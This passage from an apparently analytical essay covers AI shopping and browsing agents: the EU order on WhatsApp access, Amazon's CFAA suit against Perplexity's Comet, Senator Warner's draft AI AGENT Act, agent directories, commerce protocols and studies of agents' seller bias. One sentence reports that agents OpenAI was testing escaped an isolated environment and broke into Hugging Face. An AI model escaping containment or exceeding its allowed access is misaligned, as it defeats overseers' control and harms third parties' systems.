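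The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban. On June 9, 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had already dropped the fee in May, when it offered a free month, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or, as Ribera said, until June 2029 at the latest. Breaking it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

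The order is provisional, and the Commission has not yet ruled whether Meta broke the law. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, say the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August. An EU court suspended such an order in a 2001 case against the data company IMS Health. The full text of the WhatsApp decision came out on October 20. In it, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

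Meta still bans general-purpose assistants from the WhatsApp Business Platform except where authorities have intervened. Its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), as updated on October 15, permits them only where the law requires it.

| Market | Rival assistants on WhatsApp | Fee per reply |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Allowed | None since May 13, 2026 |
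| Brazil | Allowed since March 11, 2026 | Yes |
| Türkiye | Allowed since October 15, 2026 | None |
| Everywhere else | Not allowed | Not applicable |

*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's objection that the Commission is giving OpenAI and other very large companies a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The objection was fairly weak when Meta made it in June, because businesses were paying for marketing and other messages but not for replies to customers. It has been stronger since October 1, when Meta began charging all other businesses for replies too. On WhatsApp, a European shop now pays to answer a customer's question about a kettle, while OpenAI could answer the same question for free.

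Meta sells businesses an AI agent for customer service, so it also competes with companies that use its API to provide one. By Meta's estimate, 1,000 AI replies to users in Brazil cost $40 to $50 with its own agent, including delivery. With another company's agent, they cost about $27 using a simple model and $97 using a more complex one. Delivery accounts for only $6.80 of each rival total, so it explains little of the difference. But Meta sets the delivery fee and may change it as often as every quarter.

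### The case for refusing or charging agents

Some of platforms' reasons for restricting agents are better than their record suggests. The simplest is server load, which costs them money. If customers start only 13% of the requests that reach a bank, the other 87% use its computers while nobody is waiting for an answer. Pattison and colleagues recount that in 2000 even a modest share of traffic persuaded a US judge to bar an auction-comparison company, whose crawler produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Load justifies a limit on requests, or a fee that covers the cost of serving them. It does not explain Meta's original prices, because delivering a shop assistant's reply was free and presumably takes about as much work as delivering a chatbot's.

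Fraud is a stronger reason for restricting agents on sites that handle payments. Banks and shops often bear the loss when someone makes a payment that the customer did not authorize, and agents give criminals another way to make such payments. Agents can also make fraud harder to detect, because security systems that look for unusual typing or mouse movement may be of little use when a program is operating the site. A bank can reasonably ask an agent to identify itself and have its user confirm large transfers. These measures would be hard to justify if the bank exempted its own agent.

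Privacy most clearly justifies refusing access when the data belongs to someone other than the user. A Facebook user could not properly consent on behalf of 300 friends, and an agent that reads someone's messages also reads what other people wrote. The argument is much weaker for a customer's own bank balance or order history.

Agents make lost advertising the most pressing reason to close or price an interface, because a program that reads a page for someone doesn't look at the ads. Suppose a shopping site earns $20 for every 1,000 page views from sponsored listings. An agent that opens ten pages instead of a human customer costs the site about 20 cents. With browsing open and the first set of numbers above, the agent could pay that much for a tool and still come out 48 cents ahead. With the better browser, it would pay at most 8 cents, so the site would lose money on each visit unless it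 raised its prices or closed its pages. Agents that browse well could therefore undermine free sites even if neither side means harm.

Blocking agents has drawbacks too. Publishers faced a similar loss from ad blockers, and some refused to show articles until readers switched the blocker off. Gamba and colleagues describe field experiments at Forbes in which this reduced engagement, especially among less loyal readers. Showing less intrusive ads kept a larger audience, and some readers gradually agreed to let ads through. Agents won't come to accept ads as those readers did, but a site may still do better by offering agents a reasonably priced tool than by shutting them out.

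Finally, a platform that expects regulators to make it keep an API open for free has less reason to build one. In the WhatsApp order, the Commission relied partly on Meta having previously opened the API to others, so a cautious company could conclude that it is safer never to open one. Regulators could largely answer this objection by allowing a fee that reflects the cost of access, as long as the platform's own AI service also has to pay it. But only the platform knows its costs, so a regulator would need the power to inspect them.

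## The law on refusing a user's agent

A platform can also ask a court to keep an agent out. Amazon did so in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar California law. In August 2026 a federal appeals court decided that neither law was likely to cover what Perplexity was doing. The decision depends heavily on where Comet's software runs, and it leaves Amazon several other ways to refuse agents.

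### How Comet shops on Amazon

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Browsers normally send each site a user-agent string, a short label naming the software making the request. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize the agent and block it. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon sent a letter late in 2025 demanding that Perplexity stop, and that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

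The appeals court's description of the agent, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes, explains why the case was hard. If a user wanted the $60 kettle from Amazon, Comet would work like this:

1. The user asks the agent, which the court calls the Assistant, to find the kettle.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
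3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions and sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

Amazon's servers exchange data only with the customer's computer, but Perplexity receives screenshots of the signed-in account, which could show the customer's address and past orders. Perplexity can therefore see most of the task, while Amazon sees what looks like an ordinary customer.

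### The injunction and the appeal

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the two courts focused on different parts of this test.

On March 9, 2026, the trial court found that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued.

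An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported this view. Power Ventures used Facebook accounts with logins the account owners had willingly shared. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing after it received a letter telling it to stop. No court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before the Amazon case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). If it applied to agents in general, a platform could override a user's permission by objecting.

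The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). When the judges heard arguments in June, they were openly unsure how to think about agents. Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung suggesting that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another judge, John Hinderaker, said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

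### Why the court said the user was the visitor

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It ruled on the question of access, so it did not have to decide whose authorization counts. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and considered the Assistant, "however advanced", a tool.

That alone would not have cleared Perplexity, because the law counts companies as persons. The court also relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The court found the Assistant closer to the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case. That extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers.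 Ropes & Gray point out that the Assistant does much more than the extension did, but the extension maker's servers didn't contact Meta's either.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of customers who simply used an AI browser. Under the principle of lenity, judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. The Supreme Court had shown similar caution in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone allowed to use a computer exceeds that permission by entering areas that are off limits, but not by using permitted information for a bad purpose.

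Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges. Amazon claimed, among other things, that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, but the court found this claim weak and abstract. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

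Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10.

By September 21 Amazon had filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet's traffic reaches Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on that fact. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's agent, from its store.

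### What Amazon can still do

The ruling is narrow. The judges were predicting, before trial, who would probably win, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow their decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had considered the question. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose provider contacts the site directly.

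| How the agent runs | Computer that contacts the site | Provider's risk under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's browser, guided by the provider's servers, like Comet | The user's | Probably low |
| In a browser on the provider's servers | The provider's | Undecided, and higher |
| On the provider's servers, calling the site's MCP server | The provider's | Low while the site accepts the agent, higher once it refuses |

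The ruling therefore gives the most protection to agents that sites find hardest to recognize. A hosted agent may come from known network addresses and sign its requests, but its provider runs a greater legal risk than a provider whose agent looks like the customer. A cautious company now has a reason to build that kind of agent. Users gain some oversight, since they can watch the browser and close it, while sites lose some. The ruling also protects agents' ability to fall back on browsing a site, which limits what the site can charge for its official tools.

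Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users, according to a footnote quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Such terms mattered in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorized access under the CFAA, but later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

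But those terms may be easier to enforce against customers than against Perplexity. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users, since it treats them as the ones accessing Amazon. Amazon is unlikely to sue someone over a small purchase, but it could easily close their account. That threat might be enough to stop a customer with years of purchases in the account from using an agent.

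Goldman also thinks Amazon could win against Perplexity on other grounds. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also helped the brokers avoid blocks by relaying their requests through its own network addresses. Ticketmaster won even though the brokers operated the software, much as Comet's users do. A claim that agents are trespassing on Amazon's servers would be harder to win. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a California court rejected such a claim over mass emails because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers.

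The ruling doesn't stop Amazon from blocking agents on its own site. The court didn't decide whether a provider may help its users get around such a block, and Ropes & Gray warns developers not to read the decision as permission to do so. EFF, which filed a brief in the case, called the ruling right legally and technically because users operate the tool. Goldman is more torn. He argues that if every site could turn its preferences into legal barriers, people would risk breaking rules they had never read, but he also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and that sites need some legal help against hostile visitors.

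### Three principles for a better rule

Pattison and colleagues propose basing the law on three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. They published the current version of their paper on July 16, when courts seemed to be moving toward requiring permission from both the user and the platform. The August ruling weakens that part of their account, at least for agents built like Comet, but it applies existing law, so it doesn't affect their case for new legislation.

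Delegation means someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. The surrogate exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. They also compare the agent to a browser, since a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers.

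An obvious objection to the delegation principle is that platforms may forbid customers to share a login with a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. This is true of the software but less so of the company behind it, because Perplexity could learn from the pages its agent sees or use them to build a rival shopping service. Pattison and colleagues would treat collecting training data as a breach of the agent's authority. Amazon would have trouble detecting that breach, so the delegation principle needs some form of disclosure to work.

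**Transparency** would require platforms to say which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. On pages open to anonymous readers, an agent could show that somebody has authorized it without naming that person. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could already enforce part of this. A company that sells a subscription while quietly degrading its customers' agents may be deceiving those customers about what they are buying.

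Perplexity won in August without identifying its agent, so the ruling gives users some freedom to delegate to agents without requiring those agents to identify themselves. It would be hard to get agents to do so without also requiring platforms to admit legitimate ones, because few providers would otherwise make their agents easier to block.

**Proportional restriction** would supply that duty. A platform could restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and only if the restriction helps, no milder measure would work as well, and its costs don't outweigh its benefits. If Amazon banned all agents to prevent fraud, the ban would help, but it would not be allowed if requiring customers to confirm each purchase worked about as well. Valid reasons for a restriction include server load, fraud, safety, other people's privacy and protecting a space meant for humans, such as a support group,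 but not protecting the platform's competitive position.

Platforms' most basic objection is that they own their servers and owe nothing to rivals. US competition law largely supports them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept that this is current law but want legislators to change it. They add that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which, like agents, change how a user deals with a site without the site owner's consent.

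An agent that reads a page for its user is comparable to a screen reader, but a screen reader doesn't multiply its user's visits. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may produce 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Agents can also use up other people's time. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing and creating Wikipedia articles, and the site's volunteers banned it. Volunteers can manage one such agent, but hundreds could overwhelm the people who check new articles.

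Pattison and colleagues say their principles would allow Wikipedia's ban, which is probably right. But a site that restricts agents must gather evidence that the restriction is necessary, from actual incidents or safety tests. Amazon can afford to do that and to defend the restriction in court. Most volunteer sites and small shops can't, so they might admit agents they have good reason to refuse. The principles therefore seem best suited to large platforms, where users also have the fewest alternatives.

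### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29, 2026. It would cover only consumer platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon would have to admit agents, but an independent kettle shop would not.

Under the draft, a startup's shopping agent would reach Amazon in four steps:

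1. The startup registers with the FTC. The agency may let it vouch for its own compliance, and then the FTC or an approved certifier has up to 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. The user authorizes the agent to act within stated limits, and can easily revoke this.
3. Amazon gives the agent access through an interface on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If Amazon's own agent gets an interface, rivals get an equivalent one.
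4. If Amazon refuses the agent on security or privacy grounds, it must give the startup its reasons and report them to the FTC. The startup gets 14 days to fix the problem, a figure the draft marks as provisional, and can appeal to the FTC.

Platforms could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. A provider could ask the FTC to review the fee. Platforms also couldn't redesign their interfaces in ways that unreasonably undermined agents' access. They would have to give reasonable notice of changes, though it's unclear from the draft whether the 30 days Reddit gave Apollo would have been enough.

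In return, agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, for example by recommending a worse kettle because the seller paid a commission. It could not use the user's data for advertising, or hand its authority to another company's agent without specific permission. It would also have to keep records of what it did and show them to the user on request. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects these duties to push providers away from advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees.

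Enforcing loyalty will be difficult. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that shoppers balance price against quality, status and ethics, and often don't state these preferences. If an agent picks a kettle its provider favors, it may be hard to tell whether the agent was self-dealing or honestly misread the user's taste. The proposal also leaves open who pays for mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected.

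The bill and the August ruling mostly concern different agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the bill gives agents a separate "door" into the platform but doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. Hosted agents, which the ruling didn't protect, would gain a right of access, while browser agents such as Comet would still depend on the ruling. The danger is that platforms would cite the separate door as a reason to block agents everywhere else.

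### Whether a vetted list would be a new gate

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the registry as a list of approved agent providers. Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that the law would let startups compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. The terms would probably be more equal than they are now. A startup that Amazon blocks today may get no reason and has nobody to appeal to. Under the draft it would get both, and the public could read Amazon's report on the refusal with sensitive details removed.

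A platform could still refuse any agent whose provider had not registered, and the draft counts a person who runs an agent for their own use as a provider. Someone with an open-source agent on a home computer would therefore have to register with a federal agency before using it through Amazon's interface. The draft doesn't say whether providers can start work as soon as they vouch for themselves, which largely determines how much of an obstacle registration would be. A large company could wait 180 days for an evaluation, but a startup might run out of money in that time. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal.

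Several certifiers could evaluate agents, which would spread the power to approve them. The draft bars any certifier that one agent provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue. But a certifier that got 20% of its revenue from each of five large AI companies would qualify and might write standards that suit all five. A certified provider is presumed to comply with its duties, so large customers may come to expect certification even though the law would leave it optional.

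The weakest point of the registration requirement may be its reliance on the FTC. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and thinks the requirement may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. The agency could remove a provider only for violating its duties, but one of those duties is to avoid any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user. That duty is so broad that an administration that disliked an AI company could probably find grounds to remove it.

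The proposal would make refusals much easier to challenge, but it would also move some of the power to permit agents from many platforms to one agency. That trade-off is reasonable as long as people can bypass the list by running an agent in their own browser. If platforms blocked those agents, a company that lost its registration could lose access to every large platform at once, which no single platform can cause today.

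Security worries could make platforms' refusals easier to defend. Warner's bill, S. 5051, would let platforms set security conditions and cut off malicious agents. He formally introduced it on July 21, the day OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident in presenting the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that month that the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

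### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already requires large platforms to open some of their systems to others. It applies to companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", including Amazon for its marketplace. Goodman sees Warner's proposal as taking the same approach, and warns that this approach is difficult because the DMA's interoperability rules have been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

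The EU's Digital Markets Act gives agents only limited help. It requires gatekeepers to give users, and third parties that users authorize, free and continuous access to the data those users provide or generate. An agent provider could use this to obtain a customer's order history from Amazon. Another rule requires the owners of designated operating systems and virtual assistants to let outside companies use the same features as their own services. That could help a rival agent work on a phone, but the rule doesn't cover online shops.

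Warner's bill would give users a general right to have an agent act for them on a platform, but neither rule does. When the Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, it relied on general competition law, which requires a separate investigation of each company. The DMA requires the Commission to reconsider gatekeepers' obligations every three years, starting in 2026, and each review is a chance to propose a right of delegation. The current DMA would let a European user's agent fetch the record of a kettle order from Amazon but would not give it a right to place the order.

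## Agent companies, directories and default choices

Even if every online shop had to admit agents, an agent buying a kettle would still have to choose a shop. Many users ask for a kettle without naming a seller, which gives the agent provider a lot of influence over who makes the sale.

### How an agent ends up at one shop

If the user types "find me a good kettle for $60", the agent could reach a shop in several ways:

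- The user has already connected the shop's MCP server to the agent.
- The agent's app suggests a shop from the provider's directory, a catalogue of tools that the provider has accepted.
- The provider runs a shopping service and shows products from shops that have sent it their catalogues.
- The agent searches the web and opens one of the results.

The user picks the shop only in the first case. Otherwise the choice depends on how the provider or a search engine ranks the shops, and on which result the model tends to select.

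A hosted agent can call only the servers its provider allows. Anthropic has a directory of servers for Claude, but users can also add unlisted ones as "custom connectors". In a company with a team plan, an account owner has to add a connector before other staff can use it, so the employer can also refuse it.

### What the directories allow

OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The current rules are in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, and Anthropic publishes a similar policy for Claude.

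| | OpenAI's ChatGPT Directory | Anthropic's Connectors Directory |
|---|---|---|
| Review | OpenAI verifies the developer and reviews the plugin | Anthropic scans the server automatically and lists it as "Community", then tests some servers more fully for a "Verified" label |
| Selling | Physical goods only, and customers normally pay on the shop's own site | No financial transactions without Anthropic's written permission |
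| Advertising | Plugins may not serve ads | No ads, sponsored content or paid placement |
| Promotion | Useful and popular plugins may get better placement or suggestions in chat | Usage determines ranking, and Claude may suggest any listed connector |

The kettle shop's `buy_kettle` tool would probably fail both reviews because it charges a saved card. The shop could instead list a tool that finds the kettle and sends the user to its checkout, but then the agent couldn't place an order while the user slept.

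OpenAI's guidelines also favor its own features. A plugin should do something that ChatGPT doesn't already do, so OpenAI could refuse a price-comparison plugin because ChatGPT compares products itself. Other rules protect users by barring shops from charging ChatGPT users extra or offering them a worse version of a feature than the shop's website has. The ban on extra charges would stop shops from adding the kind of agent fee that some platforms want.

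Both companies also restrict generic tools. Anthropic rejects any single tool that can both read and change data. OpenAI rejects generic tools that run operations it hasn't had a chance to review individually. These rules help oversight because the agent's app can identify a risky tool and ask the user before calling it. But Bechard and colleagues found that agents often fail with narrow tools. The agents may then go back to the ordinary page, where nobody has reviewed the available actions.

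A high place in a ranking by usage is harder to buy than an advert, but a new shop has no usage and so starts near the bottom. Anthropic charges nothing for a listing and says it never recommends one connector over another. Yet Claude suggests connectors during chats, and if two kettle shops suit the request, Anthropic's software has to put one first. Anthropic also chooses some launch partners itself and makes rare exceptions to its terms for strategic partners.

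The open MCP Registry is a public list of servers that other directories can draw on. Anthropic notes that publishers must prove they own their domain to be listed in the registry, but not in Anthropic's own directory. This proof helps show who published an entry, but a dishonest shop can also own a domain. An open registry makes it harder for one company to keep a shop off every list, but it brings the shop customers only if the apps people use draw on it.

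### Buying inside a chat

Being listed in a directory doesn't let a shop take payment inside the chat. AI companies and their partners have written separate protocols for that. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, and OpenAI used it for a ChatGPT feature called Instant Checkout. With ACP, buying the kettle works like this:

1. The shop sends OpenAI a file of its products, prices and stock.
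2. The user chooses the kettle in ChatGPT. OpenAI sends the shop the item and delivery address, and the shop replies with the total.
3. The user confirms. A payment company turns the card details into a token that works only for this shop and up to this amount.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which charges it through its own payment provider and ships the kettle, or declines the order.

The product file and checkout messages contain no card details, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*. The shop remains the "merchant of record", meaning it is the legal seller and handles refunds. The customer pays the shop, and OpenAI planned to charge the shop a fee on each completed sale.

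Google and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026. First Pier's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)* says UCP competes directly with ACP and was first available in Gemini and Google's AI search. A shop using UCP publishes a description of the checkout functions it supports, and an agent sends the order to the shop. The shop is still the seller and receives the customer's money. UCP also works with AP2, Google's payment protocol, in which the user's approval is a signed "mandate".

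Any business can adopt the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), according to its website, but shops had to apply to OpenAI to join Instant Checkout. Google likewise decides which shops can sell inside its own products.

Joining Instant Checkout could also affect a shop's ranking. OpenAI said at launch that items sold this way would get no general preference. But if several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT's ranking would take into account whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with factors such as price and availability. A shop that had not enabled it could therefore lose a sale to one that had, even if both charged the same price.

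OpenAI soon moved away from this model. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that the company had switched its focus to finding and comparing products by March 2026. OpenAI's plugin guidelines still described Instant Checkout as a beta in October, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* reported in November that the checkout project was over.

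On November 13 OpenAI launched a replacement, ChatGPT Wallet, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), an agent can pay without seeing the user's card details, and shops can accept the payment with their existing systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user has to pass a security check, such as Face ID, for every purchase.

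| | Who can refuse the shop | Who can refuse the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| ACP in Instant Checkout | OpenAI, when the shop applies | The user, the shop or the payment companies |
| UCP in Google's products | Google | The user, the shop or the payment companies |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Mainly the card networks and banks, since a shop that takes cards needs no new checkout | The user, the shop or the payment companies |

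The wallet seems better for small shops, because they no longer need to apply for a special checkout. But their traffic filters have to let the agent in, and OpenAI still supplies the agent that chooses where to shop. When a user approves the payment for a kettle, the agent may already have rejected a dozen others.

### Which seller an agent prefers

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents favor certain sites even when the options are equally suitable. The researchers gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. The agents searched the web, read up to ten results at a time and selected from them. Another model, which couldn't see the sources' names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result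 appeared once in every position.

They then estimated a rating `β` for each site, setting the average site at zero, and converted it into a preference score `τ`:

```
τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))
```

Here `ν` accounts for ties, in which the agent selects both results or neither. A score of 0.10 means that the agent is expected to select the site's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average site. All 12 models favored Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two favored Target, another general retailer.

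These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. The typical model selected the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a favored site and the better one came from a site the model avoided, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Agents also selected an otherwise identical item more often when it carried a favored site's name, so the name itself has an effect.

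Some of this may be sensible, since a shopper might prefer Walmart for its returns policy, which wouldn't appear among the requirements. But the agents' preference weakened when the researchers supplied missing information, which suggests that the agents were partly guessing from the name. The researchers also showed that training can create such a preference when one site has the better item more often, and that balancing the training examples can reduce it. A provider could therefore correct a bias, or create one that no user would notice from a single purchase.

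The models came from several companies but largely agreed on which sites to favor. A shop that one agent avoids may therefore do no better with another company's agent. Having several independent providers usually spreads power, but much less so if their agents all make the same choice.

The order of the list matters too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents shopping for headphones nearly always chose the first item when prices were equal. The researchers also measured how much more a product could cost before it lost this advantage. For models that paid attention to price, the limit was at most 3.2%, or $1.92 on a $60 kettle. For GPT-4o mini, an older model, it was 14%, or $8.40. With capable models, whoever orders the list can decide which of several similarly priced products an agent chooses, but can't easily get it to choose an overpriced one.

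*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that product specifications affected AI agents' rankings more than list position or brand did. It reports 14,395 trials on three models, which varied the specifications, the position, and whether the brand was real or invented. Position had about five times as large an effect as brand, and a real brand helped most when the product was of middling quality.

### A market with agents on both sides

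Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which businesses had agents too. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents, in one test to order Mexican food and in another to hire contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as:

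```
utility = value × fit − price
```

The fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If a meal costs $12 on average, the right meal at $10 scores 24 − 10 = 14, and the wrong meal at the same price scores −10.

When the software gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 cut total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

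With every model, agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. The strongest models showed little preference for businesses near the top of the search results, so the advantage came from replying quickly, and a restaurant in this market would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food.

The simulation used 2025 models, and today's are much more capable, so the exact figures are probably out of date. It also had no repeat customers, reviews or learning from bad meals. An agent reading ordinary shop pages doesn't receive competing offers, so the first-offer problem matters mainly where businesses have agents that reply. OpenAI has started to offer eligible US companies agents that answer questions, called Business Agents. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and show them together, but its operator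 would then decide how to order them.

### Loyal agents or an open market

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) predict that agents run by today's dominant platforms or their AI challengers would increase surveillance, tighten lock-in and strengthen incumbents. They want "agent advocates" that users control instead. To make these possible, they call for public access to computing power and capable models, open standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Pattison and colleagues draw on this idea and suggest that such agents could also help users find shared grievances and leave a service together.

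In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) contrast closed ecosystems, where a company decides which agents and businesses can connect, with an open web where any customer's agent can approach any business's agent. They expect most of the economic gain to come from easier communication. For example, an agent could ask 50 workshops to quote for an unusual kettle repair, which few people would do by phone. In a closed ecosystem, it could ask only workshops its provider had admitted.

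Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that an agent run in its provider's interest could mislead users even in an open market. Rothschild and colleagues' argument implies a different danger, that in a closed market even a perfectly loyal agent would miss good offers.

An experiment on sponsored recommendations supports the worry about loyalty. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book using a search page or an AI shopping assistant. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the results from the experiment's 2,012 participants. Books were randomly assigned to be sponsored, and many more people chose sponsored books with an assistant that tried to persuade them than with traditional search placement. However, when participants could keep the book or take $1, the groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment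 does not clearly show that persuasion left people with books they valued less. The stakes were low, and a persuasive agent might do more harm when someone is choosing a loan.

Bansal and colleagues' results support Rothschild and colleagues' hopes for an open market only if agents can search it well. Whoever supplies the search would then have much of the power a directory has today.

Neither loyalty nor openness would fix the preferences that Song and colleagues found. Their agents had no sponsor and searched the open web, yet they still passed over better items from sites they disfavored. Open models such as Qwen and Llama did this too. Telling agents to ignore a site's reputation helped in the experiments, but most users wouldn't know to do this. Open models at least let outsiders look for such a bias and train it away, which is a good argument for Kapoor and colleagues' demand for capable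 models that platforms don't own.

### When each person has an agent

Giving each person a separate agent can also make a group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where people shared something scarce, such as a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order with a spending cap. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when team agents could message each other.

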